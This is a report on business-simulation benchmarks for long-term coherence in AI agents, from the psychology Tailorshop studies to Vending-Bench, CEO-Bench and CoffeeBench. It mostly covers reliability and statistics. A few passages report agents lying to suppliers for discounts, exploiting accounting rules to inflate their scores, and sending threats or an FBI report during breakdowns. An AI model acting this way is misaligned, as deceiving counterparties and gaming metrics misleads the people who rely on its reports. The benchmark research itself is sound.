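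Later studies found a clear relationship with intelligence. A meta-analysis that Süß and Kretzschmar cite found an average correlation of 0.43 across all kinds of simulation and 0.34 for realistic ones like the Tailorshop. The highest estimates come from studies that combine several tests and correct for measurement error. In *Beyond IQ*, Danner, Hagemann and colleagues (2011) gave 173 employees two intelligence tests and two simulations, the Tailorshop and the space flight, and retested the 151 who returned about five months later. They estimated a correlation of 0.86 between what the two intelligence tests had in common and what the two simulations had in common. Süß and Kretzschmar conclude that there is too little evidence to treat skill at such simulations as a separate ability. Long-term coherence in agents could also turn out to be general ability rather than a separate one.

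### How unreliable scores lower a correlation

In the same study, the correlations between single Tailorshop scores and single intelligence tests were only 0.25 to 0.33. Part of the gap between these figures and 0.86 comes from unreliability. When two measures contain independent random errors, the correlation an investigator observes is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}},$$

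where $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of the two measures. Psychologists call the effect attenuation, and the correction for it goes back to Charles Spearman in 1904. Suppose that skill at running a simulated shop correlates 0.5 with skill at running a real one, that the simulation's score has a reliability of 0.5, and that the measure of real performance has a reliability of 0.6. The investigator will observe a correlation of about $0.5 \times \sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.27$. She might conclude that the simulation has little to do with real shops, when the main fault is in the measurements.

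Dividing a raw correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities corrects it for measurement error. In Danner and colleagues' study, participants' Tailorshop scores correlated 0.48 from one occasion to the next, and the intelligence tests had reliabilities of around 0.9, so a raw correlation of 0.30 becomes about 0.46. Most of the remaining gap up to 0.86 must come from whatever is specific to the Tailorshop, which the researchers' statistical model also removed.

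The correction is accurate only if the reliabilities used in it are accurate. Danner and colleagues had also estimated the Tailorshop's reliability from a single run, by treating the eleven months as separate measurements, and got 0.96. Two co-authors of that study, Funke and Holt, later explained with Fischer in *When Less Is Less* (2017) why this kind of calculation misleads. Someone could set up the company perfectly in the first month, do nothing afterwards and get full marks every month. The monthly scores are similar because each month's result depends on what happened in earlier months, so they aren't independent tests of the manager. The days of an agent's run depend on earlier days in the same way, so only separate runs can show how well a score repeats.

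Some psychologists tried to solve the reliability problem by making the simulations smaller. In MicroDYN, a participant controls a system with two or three inputs, linked by simple equations to about as many outputs, and then moves on to another system like it. In 2015, Greiff, Stadler and colleagues compared 28 small tasks, including MicroDYN tasks, with one run of the Tailorshop and concluded that the small tasks were the more valid measure. Funke and colleagues, who had helped to develop both kinds of test, thought the comparison was unbalanced. They also objected that a participant can solve nearly every MicroDYN problem by changing one input at a time and watching the result, a method that would be of little use to a manager in a real company. In their reply, *Sometimes More is Too Much*, Greiff and his co-authors complained that such judgements had rested more on opinion than on data.

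Many short, similar tasks give a steady score, but perhaps by leaving out much of what makes management difficult. Evaluators of agents face the same trade-off when they decide whether to spend their budget on a few year-long runs or hundreds of short ones.

### Scores and performance at work

Very few studies have compared people's scores in these simulations with their job performance. According to Danner and colleagues, Kersting (2001) found that the scores of 73 policemen in a simulation correlated 0.37 with their supervisors' ratings, and 0.29 after he controlled for intelligence. Because the sample was small, the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.37 is wide, from about 0.15 to 0.55.

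In Danner and colleagues' sample of 158 employees, the number of good months in the Tailorshop correlated 0.19 with supervisors' ratings, with an interval from about 0.03 to 0.34. The total change in the company's value correlated 0.15, which was not statistically significant. Neither score was related to income. *Beyond IQ* estimated a correlation of 0.25 between ratings and what the two simulations had in common, but this adds little independent confirmation because the two papers appear to describe the same group of people. They report the same average age and mix of occupations.

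Controlling for intelligence raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.22. Danner and colleagues took this as evidence that the Tailorshop captures something about job performance that intelligence tests miss. It may, but intelligence had almost no correlation with the ratings in this group, so controlling for it could not have lowered the correlation much. Many other studies have found that intelligence correlates with job ratings, and Danner and colleagues suggest that it did not here because the group mixed occupations. A journalist with an IQ of 130 may get a lower rating from her editor than a broker with the same IQ gets from his boss. If ratings from different workplaces are so hard to compare, they are also a poor criterion for judging the Tailorshop.

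The true correlation might be higher than the observed 0.19, by an amount that depends on the reliabilities one assumes. It would be 0.20 if reliability is 0.96 for the Tailorshop and 0.91 for the supervisors' ratings, where 0.91 measures how consistently supervisors answered five questions. It would be 0.35 using the Tailorshop's reliability of 0.48 across repeated runs and 0.60 for the ratings, a value hiring researchers often use. The second pair is more realistic, because one supervisor's consistent answers do not show that another supervisor would agree. But an employer would not benefit from the higher figure, because they have to use scores that contain these errors.

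Employers have much more experience with two other kinds of simulated task. In a work sample, an applicant does a piece of the job, such as repairing an engine. In an assessment centre, trained observers watch applicants do several exercises, such as a mock meeting. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, reviewed how well these and other hiring methods predict job performance and concluded that they predict it considerably less well than researchers had thought.

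Sackett and colleagues used 54 studies of work samples, in which the average observed correlation with job performance was 0.26. Correcting for errors in the measures of job performance, but not in the test, raised it to 0.33. The estimate for assessment centres was 0.29. Until then, most researchers had relied on estimates of 0.54 for work samples and 0.37 for assessment centres. A correlation of 0.33 is useful but modest. If both measures follow bell-shaped distributions, an applicant who scores in the top half on the work sample has about a 61 percent chance of being in the top half at the job, compared with 50 percent for someone picked at random.

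The new estimates are lower partly because some of the studies are newer, and partly because Sackett and colleagues rejected many of the earlier corrections for range restriction. Range restriction lowers a correlation when the people in a study differ less from one another than the applicants do. A company that hires only the top scorers on a test will see little connection between their scores and their later work, since all of them scored well. Researchers had measured the restriction in studies of applicants, where it can be large, and then applied the same correction to studies of existing employees, where it is usually small.

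Validity also varies between settings. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, estimated that it should exceed 0.21 for work samples and 0.17 for assessment centres in about nine in ten settings. They also found that methods tied to a particular job, such as work samples and structured interviews, tended to predict better than tests of general qualities such as intelligence and personality. This supports designing benchmarks that sample real tasks rather than try to isolate one capability, at least for predicting performance in a known job.

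### From people to agents

The attenuation formula applies to any scores with random errors, whoever or whatever produced them. If an agent's balance in a simulated shop correlates weakly with its profit in a real one, nobody can interpret the result without knowing how much each figure varies from run to run. Agents make this easier to find out. People remember their first attempt at the Tailorshop, while an agent can start every run from the same state with no memory of the others. Averaging independent runs also raises reliability. If one run has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ runs has

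$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r},$$

so four runs with a reliability of 0.48 each would together reach about 0.79. Even a perfectly reliable Tailorshop score would still partly measure skill at the Tailorshop, and only other simulations can show how large that part is.

Range restriction also affects tests of AI agents. If companies let only the highest-scoring models run real shops, the scores may seem to predict very little about how those models perform, even if the scores separate good agents from bad ones across the whole range.

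The coefficients do not apply to language models, so the 0.33 for work samples is not an estimate of how well a simulated job predicts a model's performance in a real one. The coefficients depend on how abilities vary together in people, and abilities may vary together differently in models. A person who can write a fluent business plan can usually also remember having paid an invoice, but a model may do the first well and fail at the second.

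There are also far fewer models than people to test. If ten models gave a correlation of 0.5 between simulated and real profit, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.19 to 0.86, even assuming the models were independent. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, and one model may be a further-trained version of another, so ten related models may provide little more information than three or four unrelated ones.

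Most of the Heidelberg employees had probably never seen anything like the Tailorshop, but a language model may have been trained on similar material. Funke published the Tailorshop's equations in 1983 and the researchers put its software online, so the model may have read the equations. Its developer may also have trained it on thousands of simulated businesses. As with coached pupils, its score may then rise without any improvement in its work. If only some developers train their models this way, the scores may predict real profits poorly, even if they would predict them well among models without such training.

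## Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business

Andon Labs released Vending-Bench in February 2025 and Vending-Bench 2 later that year. Like the Tailorshop, the benchmark puts one decision-maker in charge of a small business and reduces the outcome to a sum of money.

Models from early 2025 often failed within a few simulated weeks. Recent models nearly always last the full year and differ mainly in how much money they make. Scores from the two periods therefore support different conclusions about long-term coherence.

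### The 2025 design

In the original version, the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. It has tools to search the web, read and send email, check its money and stored stock, and keep notes. It operates the machine only by instructing a second agent, which stands in for a worker on site and can fill the machine, collect the cash and set prices.

To buy stock, the agent looks up a wholesaler and writes to it. A language model writes the wholesaler's reply, using web data about real products. The goods reach the agent's storage a few days after it orders and pays, and the agent has to tell the worker to move them into the machine. A program calculates what customers buy each day.

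The agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its own record, or a little over 20,000 English words (a token is a word or part of a word). It loses the contents of older messages unless it made a note of them. A full run uses more than 20 million tokens, largely because the harness sends the recent record to the model again at every step.

A run ends after 2,000 messages if the agent has not gone bankrupt first. The score is the agent's net worth, which is its cash plus the money still in the machine and the value of unsold stock. Because the limit is on messages, not days, an agent that uses more messages each day, for example to double-check its work, has fewer days in which to sell. At ten messages a day, a run lasts about 200 days, and at forty it lasts only 50.

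### How the simulation sets a day's sales

For each product, a language model supplies three numbers: the sales on an ordinary day, a reference price, and an elasticity, which is roughly the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by one percent. The program uses these numbers to calculate sales, then adjusts the result for the day of the week, the season and the weather.

A simplified rule shows what an agent has to find out. The rule and its numbers are invented for illustration, and Andon Labs' own formula is more complicated. Let $B$ be ordinary daily sales, $p_0$ the reference price, $e$ the elasticity and $p$ the price that the agent sets. Daily sales are then

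$$q = B\left(1 - e\,\frac{p - p_0}{p_0}\right).$$

Suppose that 10 cans of cola sell per day at a reference price of 2 dollars, with an elasticity of 1.5. At 2.50 dollars, which is 25 percent above the reference price, sales fall by 37.5 percent to 6.25 cans. If each can costs the agent $c$ dollars, its daily profit is $(p-c)q$, and the price that makes this largest is

$$p^* = \frac{1}{2}\left(p_0 + \frac{p_0}{e} + c\right).$$

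With a cost of 1 dollar, the best price is about 2.17 dollars.

| Price of a can | Cans sold per day | Daily profit if a can costs $1.00 | Daily profit if a can costs $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 13.75 | $6.88 | $13.75 |
| $2.00 | 10.00 | $10.00 | $15.00 |
| $2.17 | 8.75 | $10.21 | $14.58 |
| $2.50 | 6.25 | $9.38 | $12.50 |
| $3.00 | 2.50 | $5.00 | $6.25 |

An agent that charges the reference price earns 10 dollars a day, only 2 percent less than it would at the best price. Any price from about 1.80 to 2.54 dollars brings in at least 90 percent of the maximum. The agent doesn't know the reference price, but it can probably guess it, because a language model generated that price and the agent is a language model that has learned what a can of cola costs from much the same text. Weeks of experiments with the price would therefore increase its earnings very little.

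At least under this simple rule, an agent has much more to gain from bargaining over the wholesale price than from studying its customers. If it persuades the wholesaler to halve that price, profit at the reference price rises from 10 dollars to 15.

Demand at a real machine is harder to predict. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates 20 vending machines run by one agent for 180 days, with demand estimated from six months of sales at 99 real machines. The agent chooses from 1,372 products, and what sells in a factory may not sell on a campus. The paper's comparison of business benchmarks lists Vending-Bench as a single machine that is not based on real commercial data.

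Shi and colleagues checked their demand model against eight weeks of real sales that they had not used to fit it. Predicted total sales came within 0.7 percent of the real figure. For individual machines in individual weeks, the errors added up to 47 percent of sales, compared with 56 percent for a forecast that repeated the average of the previous four weeks. However, they chose their own values for the elasticities and the cost of the goods, and did not test how their simulated customers respond to price. Their records make the simulated mix of products more believable, but an agent that sets prices well in AutoVend may still misjudge real customers.

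### Results from 2025

Backlund and Petersson tested the models of early 2025, running each one five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with a mean net worth of \$2,217.93. Its worst run ended at \$476, so the other four averaged about \$2,650. All the models had runs that went badly wrong.

For comparison, one person ran the business for five hours and reached \$844.05. They bargained with suppliers, tried many products to see what sold, and looked up past sales statistics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected that sales were better on certain days, which the person missed. The person thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they played, and Backlund and Petersson expected people's results to vary much less than the models'. Both expectations are plausible, but a single attempt can't confirm them. The person's five hours and a model's 2,000 messages may also cover different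 numbers of simulated days, which makes the two totals hard to compare.

For some of the weaker models, the mean mostly reflected how many of the five runs had collapsed. Gemini 1.5 Flash reached a high net worth in one run and failed within a few days in the other four. If its true success rate were one in five, another five runs would have a 33 percent chance of no successes and a 26 percent chance of two or more, so the model could have ranked much higher or lower by luck.

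Most collapses began with the same misunderstanding. After placing an order, the agent received an e-mail with the expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it assumed the goods had arrived and told the worker to fill the machine. Sometimes the delivery came later in the day, so the worker reported that there was nothing in storage. The agent could have solved the problem by checking again that evening, but it typically concluded that something had gone seriously wrong.

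The models then behaved in different ways. Claude 3.5 Haiku concluded that a supplier had taken its money and sent nothing, and e-mailed the supplier daily threats of legal action, with deadlines that shrank from thirty days to one second. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it had only a few dollars left when it had about half its starting money. In its worst run, o3-mini began writing the names of its tools as ordinary text instead of calling them, and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 2.0 Flash was one of the few to recover. It declared that its business had failed, but hundreds of messages later it found the date on an old e-mail, inferred that the goods had arrived after all, and resumed selling.

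In the best-known run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. A real shopkeeper could have cancelled the lease, but the simulation gave the model no way to close the business. The simulation also did not include an FBI that could reply, and whenever the model stopped, the harness prompted it to continue its mission. The later messages are therefore poor evidence about coherence, because the model had nothing sensible left to do. Its earlier decision to give up a business that still had nearly all its money is a more telling failure.

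The transcript of that run shows 24 dollars in lost fees and 476 dollars remaining, which matches Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lowest score. If that score came from this run, an agent that abandoned its business after about twelve fees lost less than 5 percent of its starting money. An agent that kept trying but bought stock nobody wanted could finish lower, so a low net worth did not show whether an agent had given up or managed badly.

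### Did full memory cause the collapses?

Backlund and Petersson concluded that full memory did not explain the meltdowns, partly because the day sales stopped and the day the 30,000-token memory filled up had a correlation of only 0.167. They calculated this across nine models, using each model's average for both days.

Nine models are too few to establish that there is no relationship. The 95 percent confidence interval around the correlation of 0.167 runs from about −0.56 to 0.75. The result is also mostly due to one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which took 111 days on average to fill its memory but stopped selling after 25. Without it, the correlation among the other eight is about 0.81, a figure calculated from Backlund and Petersson's published averages but not reported by them. There is no good reason to exclude Gemini 2.0 Pro, but a conclusion that depends so heavily on one model is weak.

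The higher figure would not prove that full memory caused sales to stop, either. A model that uses few messages per day fills its memory on a later day. If it tends to go wrong after a certain number of messages, it also stops selling later, so the two dates would rise together even if memory had no effect on sales. No correlation across models can establish the cause, because models differ in many ways besides when their memory fills.

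Backlund and Petersson had better arguments. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling an average of 24 days before its memory was full, and Gemini 2.0 Pro 86 days before, so full memory can hardly explain those failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled. If a growing mass of text confuses a model, its performance should decline while the text is growing, but the text had stopped growing well before Sonnet stopped selling. All the models could accept at least 100,000 tokens, far more than the harness gave them, although a model may accept a long text and still use it poorly.

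These arguments are stronger against confusion as the cause than against forgetting. Once the memory is full, every new message pushes out an old one. An agent might manage for weeks before it needs a supplier's address that has been pushed out, so forgetting could still be the cause even after a delay of 51 days.

Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with more memory. If forgetting were the main problem, more memory should have helped. The result suggests instead that long inputs did some harm. The model used its note-taking tools about equally often in all three conditions, so better notes do not seem to explain the advantage of a small memory. But the experiment tested only one model, and its results varied widely from run to run.

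Backlund's account has since changed. In a June 2026 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Reality*, he said that almost the main lesson of the first version was that very full context windows "crashed the models", and that developers were not yet training models for such long inputs. He was recalling this in conversation, not presenting a new analysis, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's summary that the breakdowns do not stem from memory limits. The evidence from 2025 supports a weaker claim, that full memory was not the only cause. Continuing copies of the same half-finished run with different amounts of memory would show how much full memory contributed.

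### A harder business

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* keeps the original's starting balance and daily fee, but a run lasts a simulated year unless the agent fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. The score is the final bank balance and no longer includes unsold stock, so a good manager has to let stock run down in the last weeks. An agent that only ended each day would run out of money on day 250, so giving up early is no longer rewarded.

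Suppliers are also less honest. Some quote absurd prices or offer one deal and then try to switch to a worse one, and even honest suppliers bargain. Deliveries may come late, a trusted supplier may close, and dissatisfied customers ask for refunds. Andon Labs added these difficulties after running real vending machines. It also gave the agents better tools for notes and reminders and told them exactly how it would score them.

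While a late delivery tests whether an agent keeps track of its orders, a dishonest supplier tests its commercial judgement, even if the agent remembers every message perfectly. This makes the second version more like a real business than the first, but its score is harder to interpret as a measure of coherence alone.

Each run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. All models get the same simple harness and instructions, because the designers did not want to favour any developer. They told Latent Space that they might have favoured one by accident, since instructions can suit one model better than another for reasons people don't see.

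On 23 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance over five runs, at \$15,514.70 ± 1,074. Claude Opus 5 averaged \$11,181.87 ± 2,094 and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged \$10,936.76 ± 1,181, also over five runs each.

### Which differences are larger than chance?

The leaderboard does not define the ± beside its figures. It could be the standard deviation, which describes how far single runs typically fall from the average, or the standard error, which describes how far the average may be from the value that a very large number of runs would give. With five runs, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{5}$ (about 2.24). If GPT-6 Astra's 1,074 is a standard deviation, the standard error is about 480 dollars. If it is a standard error, the standard deviation of single runs is about 2,400 dollars.

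The clues conflict. Backlund and Petersson showed standard deviations in the charts of their 2025 paper. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, copies results from Andon Labs' leaderboard for another test, and its page on that test, *Blueprint-Bench 2*, refers to the score's standard error. This is indirect evidence that Vending-Bench 2 also uses standard errors.

The table below shows how much the answer affects the 95 percent confidence intervals for the difference between two models' averages. The intervals are calculated from the published figures by Welch's method, which allows the two models' results to have different spreads. If an interval includes zero, chance could explain which model ranked higher.

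| Comparison | Difference | Interval if ± is a standard error | Interval if ± is a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5 | $4,333 | −$1,400 to $10,100 | $1,800 to $6,900 |
| GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 4.7 | $4,578 | $900 to $8,300 | $2,900 to $6,200 |
| Claude Opus 5 over Claude Opus 4.7 | $245 | −$5,600 to $6,100 | −$2,400 to $2,800 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 over GPT-5.6 Sol (fourth) | $1,317 | −$2,800 to $5,400 | −$500 to $3,200 |

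GPT-6 Astra is clearly first if the ± is a standard deviation. If it is a standard error, the lead over Claude Opus 5 could be luck, because Claude Opus 5's runs varied so much, but GPT-6 Astra is still clearly ahead of the other eight models in the top ten. Below first place, no two adjacent models in the top ten differ reliably under either interpretation, though models several places apart sometimes do. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 is reliably ahead of every model from sixth place down if the ± is a standard deviation. If it is a standard error, Claude Opus 4.7 is reliably ahead of only the tenth model, and only barely.

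Even these intervals are approximate, because five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. The top ten also contains 45 possible pairs, so anyone who picks out the most striking ones should expect a few apparent differences by chance.

The leaderboard can show a geometric mean instead of the ordinary average. The geometric mean of five balances is the fifth root of their product, and a bad run lowers it much more than it lowers the ordinary average. An agent that finishes four runs with $10,000 and one with $100 has an ordinary average of $8,020 and a geometric mean of about $3,980. The geometric mean is more useful for judging whether an agent is reliable.

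Andon Labs also fits a line to the leading models' results by release date and finds a gain of 822 dollars a month, with an $R^2$ of 0.95, meaning that the line accounts for 95 percent of the variation. This close fit is less impressive if the chart includes a model only when it sets a new record, as its label of state-of-the-art models suggests, because each point must then be higher than the last. The chart would also leave out newer models that did worse than their predecessors, including several in 2026.

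### The 63,000-dollar strategy

The best models still earn far less than Andon Labs thinks possible. According to Epoch AI, the company estimates that a strong human strategy would earn roughly \$63,000 a year, about four times GPT-6 Astra's average balance.

Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy could make 206 dollars a day and multiplied this by 302 days to get 62,212 dollars. Adding the starting balance brings the estimate to 62,712 dollars. The calculation includes no earnings for the other 63 days of the year, presumably because even a good manager needs time to find cheap suppliers and popular products. GPT-6 Astra's gain averaged about 41 dollars a day over the full year.

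A calculation like this shows that the models are far below the maximum the simulation allows. But it describes what a player could earn by making the right choices, and it was made with knowledge of how the simulation works. A person who had to discover the suppliers and the demand by e-mail might do much worse. Epoch AI nevertheless concludes that the top models achieve only a small fraction of "skilled-human performance". The estimate cannot support that comparison until skilled people have played. The one human result from 2025, \$844.05, came from an easier version with a different scoring rule, so it is almost no guide to how people would do in the new version.

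The designers have also pointed out that a score in dollars, unlike a percentage, has no fixed maximum. But the machine's capacity and the number of customers it can attract still limit what an agent can earn. An agent that had found the cheapest suppliers and sensible prices could increase its balance much further only by doing something the designers had not foreseen.

When Andon Labs published the estimate, it wrote that models were getting better at staying coherent but did not yet show the analytical skills that the highest scores also required, so it does not attribute the gap to lost coherence.

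### Coherence, bargaining and price

Backlund said in the Latent Space interview that the models of 2025 broke down early, whereas current ones "survive the full year all the time". Survival was the clearest sign of coherence in the first version of the benchmark. If every strong model now survives, survival no longer distinguishes them, and differences in their balances must come from how well they run the business.

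Andon Labs finds that the top models use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and buy products at good prices, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers. Steady tool use is a fair indicator of coherence, while getting good prices is mainly a commercial skill, which the worked example above suggests can be worth a lot of money.

Claude Opus 4.8 was newer than Claude Opus 4.7 but scored much lower. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) compares the two models' behaviour. Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than 9,000 dollars for a "membership" in a single run. Opus 4.7 negotiated supplier prices down to about half of what Opus 4.8 accepted. These are failures of judgement and bargaining, but others look more like a loss of coherence. Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty, rewrote the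 same strategy document about a hundred times per run, and accumulated a dozen overlapping notes whose names differed in little more than capitalisation.

Andon Labs then ran the model at a lower reasoning effort setting, and it did much better, though still worse than Claude Opus 4.7. At the highest setting, it had written about five times as much reasoning, which filled the context window sooner, so the harness condensed the earlier record more than twice as often. The company hypothesizes that the model lost information each time. If so, this loss accounts for part of the low score, and a different harness might have prevented it. But less reasoning may also have helped in other ways, such as by making the model less likely to reason its way into bad decisions.

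Petersson later offered another explanation for the drop. In a 2026 talk, he said that Anthropic's published documentation described the removal of training meant to develop the model's business skills. Nobody has isolated the effect of this change. If he is right, the balance fell mainly because Anthropic stopped training the model in business skills. That would fit a test of commercial skill better than a test of coherence alone, on which the score should hardly have changed.

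A third model, Claude Fable 5, did not fit the explanation based on memory. It also scored below Claude Opus 4.7, but Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that lowering its reasoning effort made little difference, with scores clustered in the same range at every setting. General weakness is not a convincing explanation either, because the same model took first place on Andon Labs' test of drawing floor plans from photographs. Willingness to deceive may also matter, since several of the stronger models lied to suppliers to get a discount.

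The cola example shows how the balance can rank a less coherent agent above a more coherent one. Suppose one agent keeps the machine full every day of the year but always accepts the first price it is offered, 1 dollar a can. It sells at the reference price and makes 3,650 dollars before fees. A second agent forgets to restock on one day in four but has bargained the price down to 50 cents. It makes about 4,100 dollars and ranks higher.

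A high balance is still evidence of a minimum level of coherence. An agent can't turn 500 dollars into 15,000 with a single vending machine unless it keeps ordering, paying and restocking for months, so an agent that does this is very unlikely to have lost track of its business for long. But the balances of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.7 don't show whether Astra is more coherent or just a better buyer.

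The transcripts of the same runs could help to distinguish poor bargaining from a loss of coherence. An evaluator could count the days on which the machine stood empty while stock sat in storage, the orders that an agent placed twice, and the refunds that it promised but never issued. The evaluator could also compare the agent's mistakes in the last two months with those in the third and fourth, when it already had suppliers. An agent that bargains badly but stays coherent would do equally well in both periods, while one that is losing coherence would get worse, however well it bargains.

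## Other simulated companies and markets

In 2026 several teams published other simulated businesses. Like Backlund and Petersson, they wanted to test whether an agent can pursue a goal over a long run where early decisions affect later ones. If the simulations measure the same capability, they should rank the same models in roughly the same order, and a model should fail in them for similar reasons. Agreement would not show which capability they measure, because newer models beat older ones at almost everything. Disagreement would be more informative, because it would suggest that the simulations measure different capabilities, unless it was due to chance.

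### A software company run for 500 days

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts an agent in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with \$1 million and no customers, and the agent's score is the company's cash after 500 simulated days. If the cash falls below zero, the run ends in bankruptcy. The agent writes Python programs that call 34 tools to set prices, buy advertising, fund research and negotiate with large customers. It can also query a database of 19 tables.

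The simulation has 26 groups of customers. Each customer has a hidden minimum quality they will accept at a given price. They subscribe if the product exceeds it, and may cancel if no plan is still acceptable. The agent cannot see how satisfied customers are or what they would pay, so it must infer both from cancellations, support tickets and complaints on a simulated social network. The agent pays costs immediately but receives revenue later. Competitors raise customers' expectations, partly in response to the agent's own improvements.

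At the start of each simulated week, the harness erases the agent's history except for its instructions and a memory file that the agent can edit. The agent's coherence from week to week therefore depends on the notes it keeps.

Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each and ranked them by their best run. Claude Fable 5 finished with \$12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with \$11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with \$2.4 million. Nine other models completed at least one run but ended with less than they started with, and four went bankrupt every time. Ranking by the best run favours models that take large risks. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in its other two runs, so its average is about \$3.8 million if a bankruptcy counts as zero.

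The results have also changed a great deal between versions. According to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital in a 500-day startup*, an earlier set of runs gave Fable 5 \$47.15 million, Opus 4.8 \$27.8 million and GPT-5.5 \$21.3 million. In the newer results, GPT-5.5's best run ended with about \$33,000, which puts it twelfth.

Chen and colleagues also tried a shorter run of 50 days, and no model finished above its starting cash. This suggests that the length of the run isn't the main difficulty. But 50 days may be too few to recover the cost of winning customers, so the result doesn't rule out a separate problem with long runs. They also tested Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, two popular programming harnesses. Both models took fewer steps per simulated day and did worse.

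### A program that beats the models

Chen and colleagues also wrote a program that runs NovaMind without a language model. It keeps prices, usage limits and product tiers fixed, spends its advertising and development money on a few customer groups, and adjusts computing capacity to recent use. It finished with \$15.8 million, more than the best run of any model. In the earlier results, it had beaten all but three models.

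Chen and colleagues write that success requires "continually revising strategy", but their program adjusts only capacity. It ignores competitors, complaints and the state of the economy. A future model that scores \$15 million will therefore not have shown that it can adapt.

The program's result is weaker evidence of what the losing models lack. Like Andon Labs' 63,000-dollar strategy, the program drew on knowledge of how the simulation worked, and its settings were the best of many combinations tried. Suppose a random combination has a 2 percent chance of doing as well as the program. At least one of 100 random combinations will then do so with probability $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87 percent. An agent has one attempt, during which it must discover which customers to pursue, so it could keep to its purpose for all 500 days and still lose to the program because it chose the wrong ones.

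It would be fairer to tune the program in one simulated market and run it in another where customers have different preferences. If it still won, the benchmark would reward a fixed strategy, and if it lost, its high score would have come from knowledge of one market. Adaptation may also matter more at higher scores. Chen and colleagues loosely estimate that \$2.2 billion is attainable, and the program reaches less than 1 percent of that.

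### Six agents in a coffee market

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) replaces the scripted market with other agents. Two farmers, two roasters and two retailers each start with \$7,000 and trade with one another for 90 simulated days. The model being tested runs one roaster, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms.

A roaster has to buy green beans, roast them and sell the coffee, which spoils after 21 days. Buyers make offers that state a price, a quantity and a time to pay. Sellers can only accept or reject them, so bargaining takes repeated offers and messages. Each command uses half an hour of a ten-hour working day. One farm is cheaper but often delivers late or short, and the agents have to learn this from experience. A two-week festival quadruples consumer demand, and the agents know its dates but not how much demand will rise.

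The score is net income, which is revenue plus interest received, minus the cost of goods sold, operating expenses and interest paid. Unlike a cash balance, it counts a sale before the customer has paid. It also depends on accounting rules. In a separate experiment, Sugiura and colleagues gave agents sales or profit targets, and some agents exploited these rules to inflate their results.

Over three runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged \$15,925 with a standard deviation of \$3,541, and GPT-6 Astra averaged \$14,369 with a standard deviation of \$773. Chance could explain the difference. Claude Opus 5.5 came third with \$5,577. A program that follows simple pricing and stocking rules averaged \$3,163, beating three of the eight models. But its standard deviation was \$3,475, so only the two leading models are clearly better than it. A second program, which did nothing but wait, lost \$2,806, which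 provides a useful baseline for inactivity.

Much of Sonnet 5.5's income came from bargaining. Its offers for green coffee averaged 15 percent below the asking price, compared with 2 to 9 percent for the other models, and it paid about \$4 a kilogram while they paid \$5 to \$7. Sugiura and colleagues point out that farmers had only two roasters to sell to, so this tactic might work less well in a larger market. Bargaining with copies of itself may also have helped Sonnet 5.5. The way to check this is to run the market with a different background model, which the researchers also tried.

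### Where the designs differ

Four other benchmarks simulate similar economic tasks. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) has an agent run up to four online stores and bargain with suppliers, about a quarter of whom are fraudulent. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online store that holds no stock and buys each item from a wholesaler when a customer orders it. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) simulates a shop that sells to businesses abroad and must deal with tariffs and permits. *EcoGym* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2026) contains three smaller simulations: a vending business, a freelancer who must earn money without burning out, and an online platform that loses users unless the agent intervenes.

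| Benchmark | Simulated days | Score | Best model | Baseline | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO-Bench | 500 | Final cash in the best run | Claude Fable 5, \$12.6 million | Tuned program, \$15.8 million | 3 |
| CoffeeBench | 90 | Net income | Claude Sonnet 5.5, \$15,925 | Simple program, \$3,163 | 3 |
| E-Commerce Bench | 365 | Final assets, excluding stock | GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.43 million yuan | Starting money, 100,000 yuan | 5 |
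| MerchantBench | 365 | Final net assets | Qwen3.7-Max, 59,460 yuan | Simple program, 24,480 yuan; people, 217,610 yuan | 3 in each of two harnesses |
| Business Arena | 30 | Final net worth, including stock | Gemini 3.1 Pro, \$188,488 | Expert-designed program, \$436,195 | 10 |
| EcoGym, vending | 365 | Net worth | Gemini 3 Pro, 11,272 | Human players | 5 |
| EcoGym, freelance | 365 | Income | Gemini 3 Pro, 2,697 | Human players | 3 |
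| EcoGym, platform | 365 | Average daily users | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1,595 | Human players | 3 |

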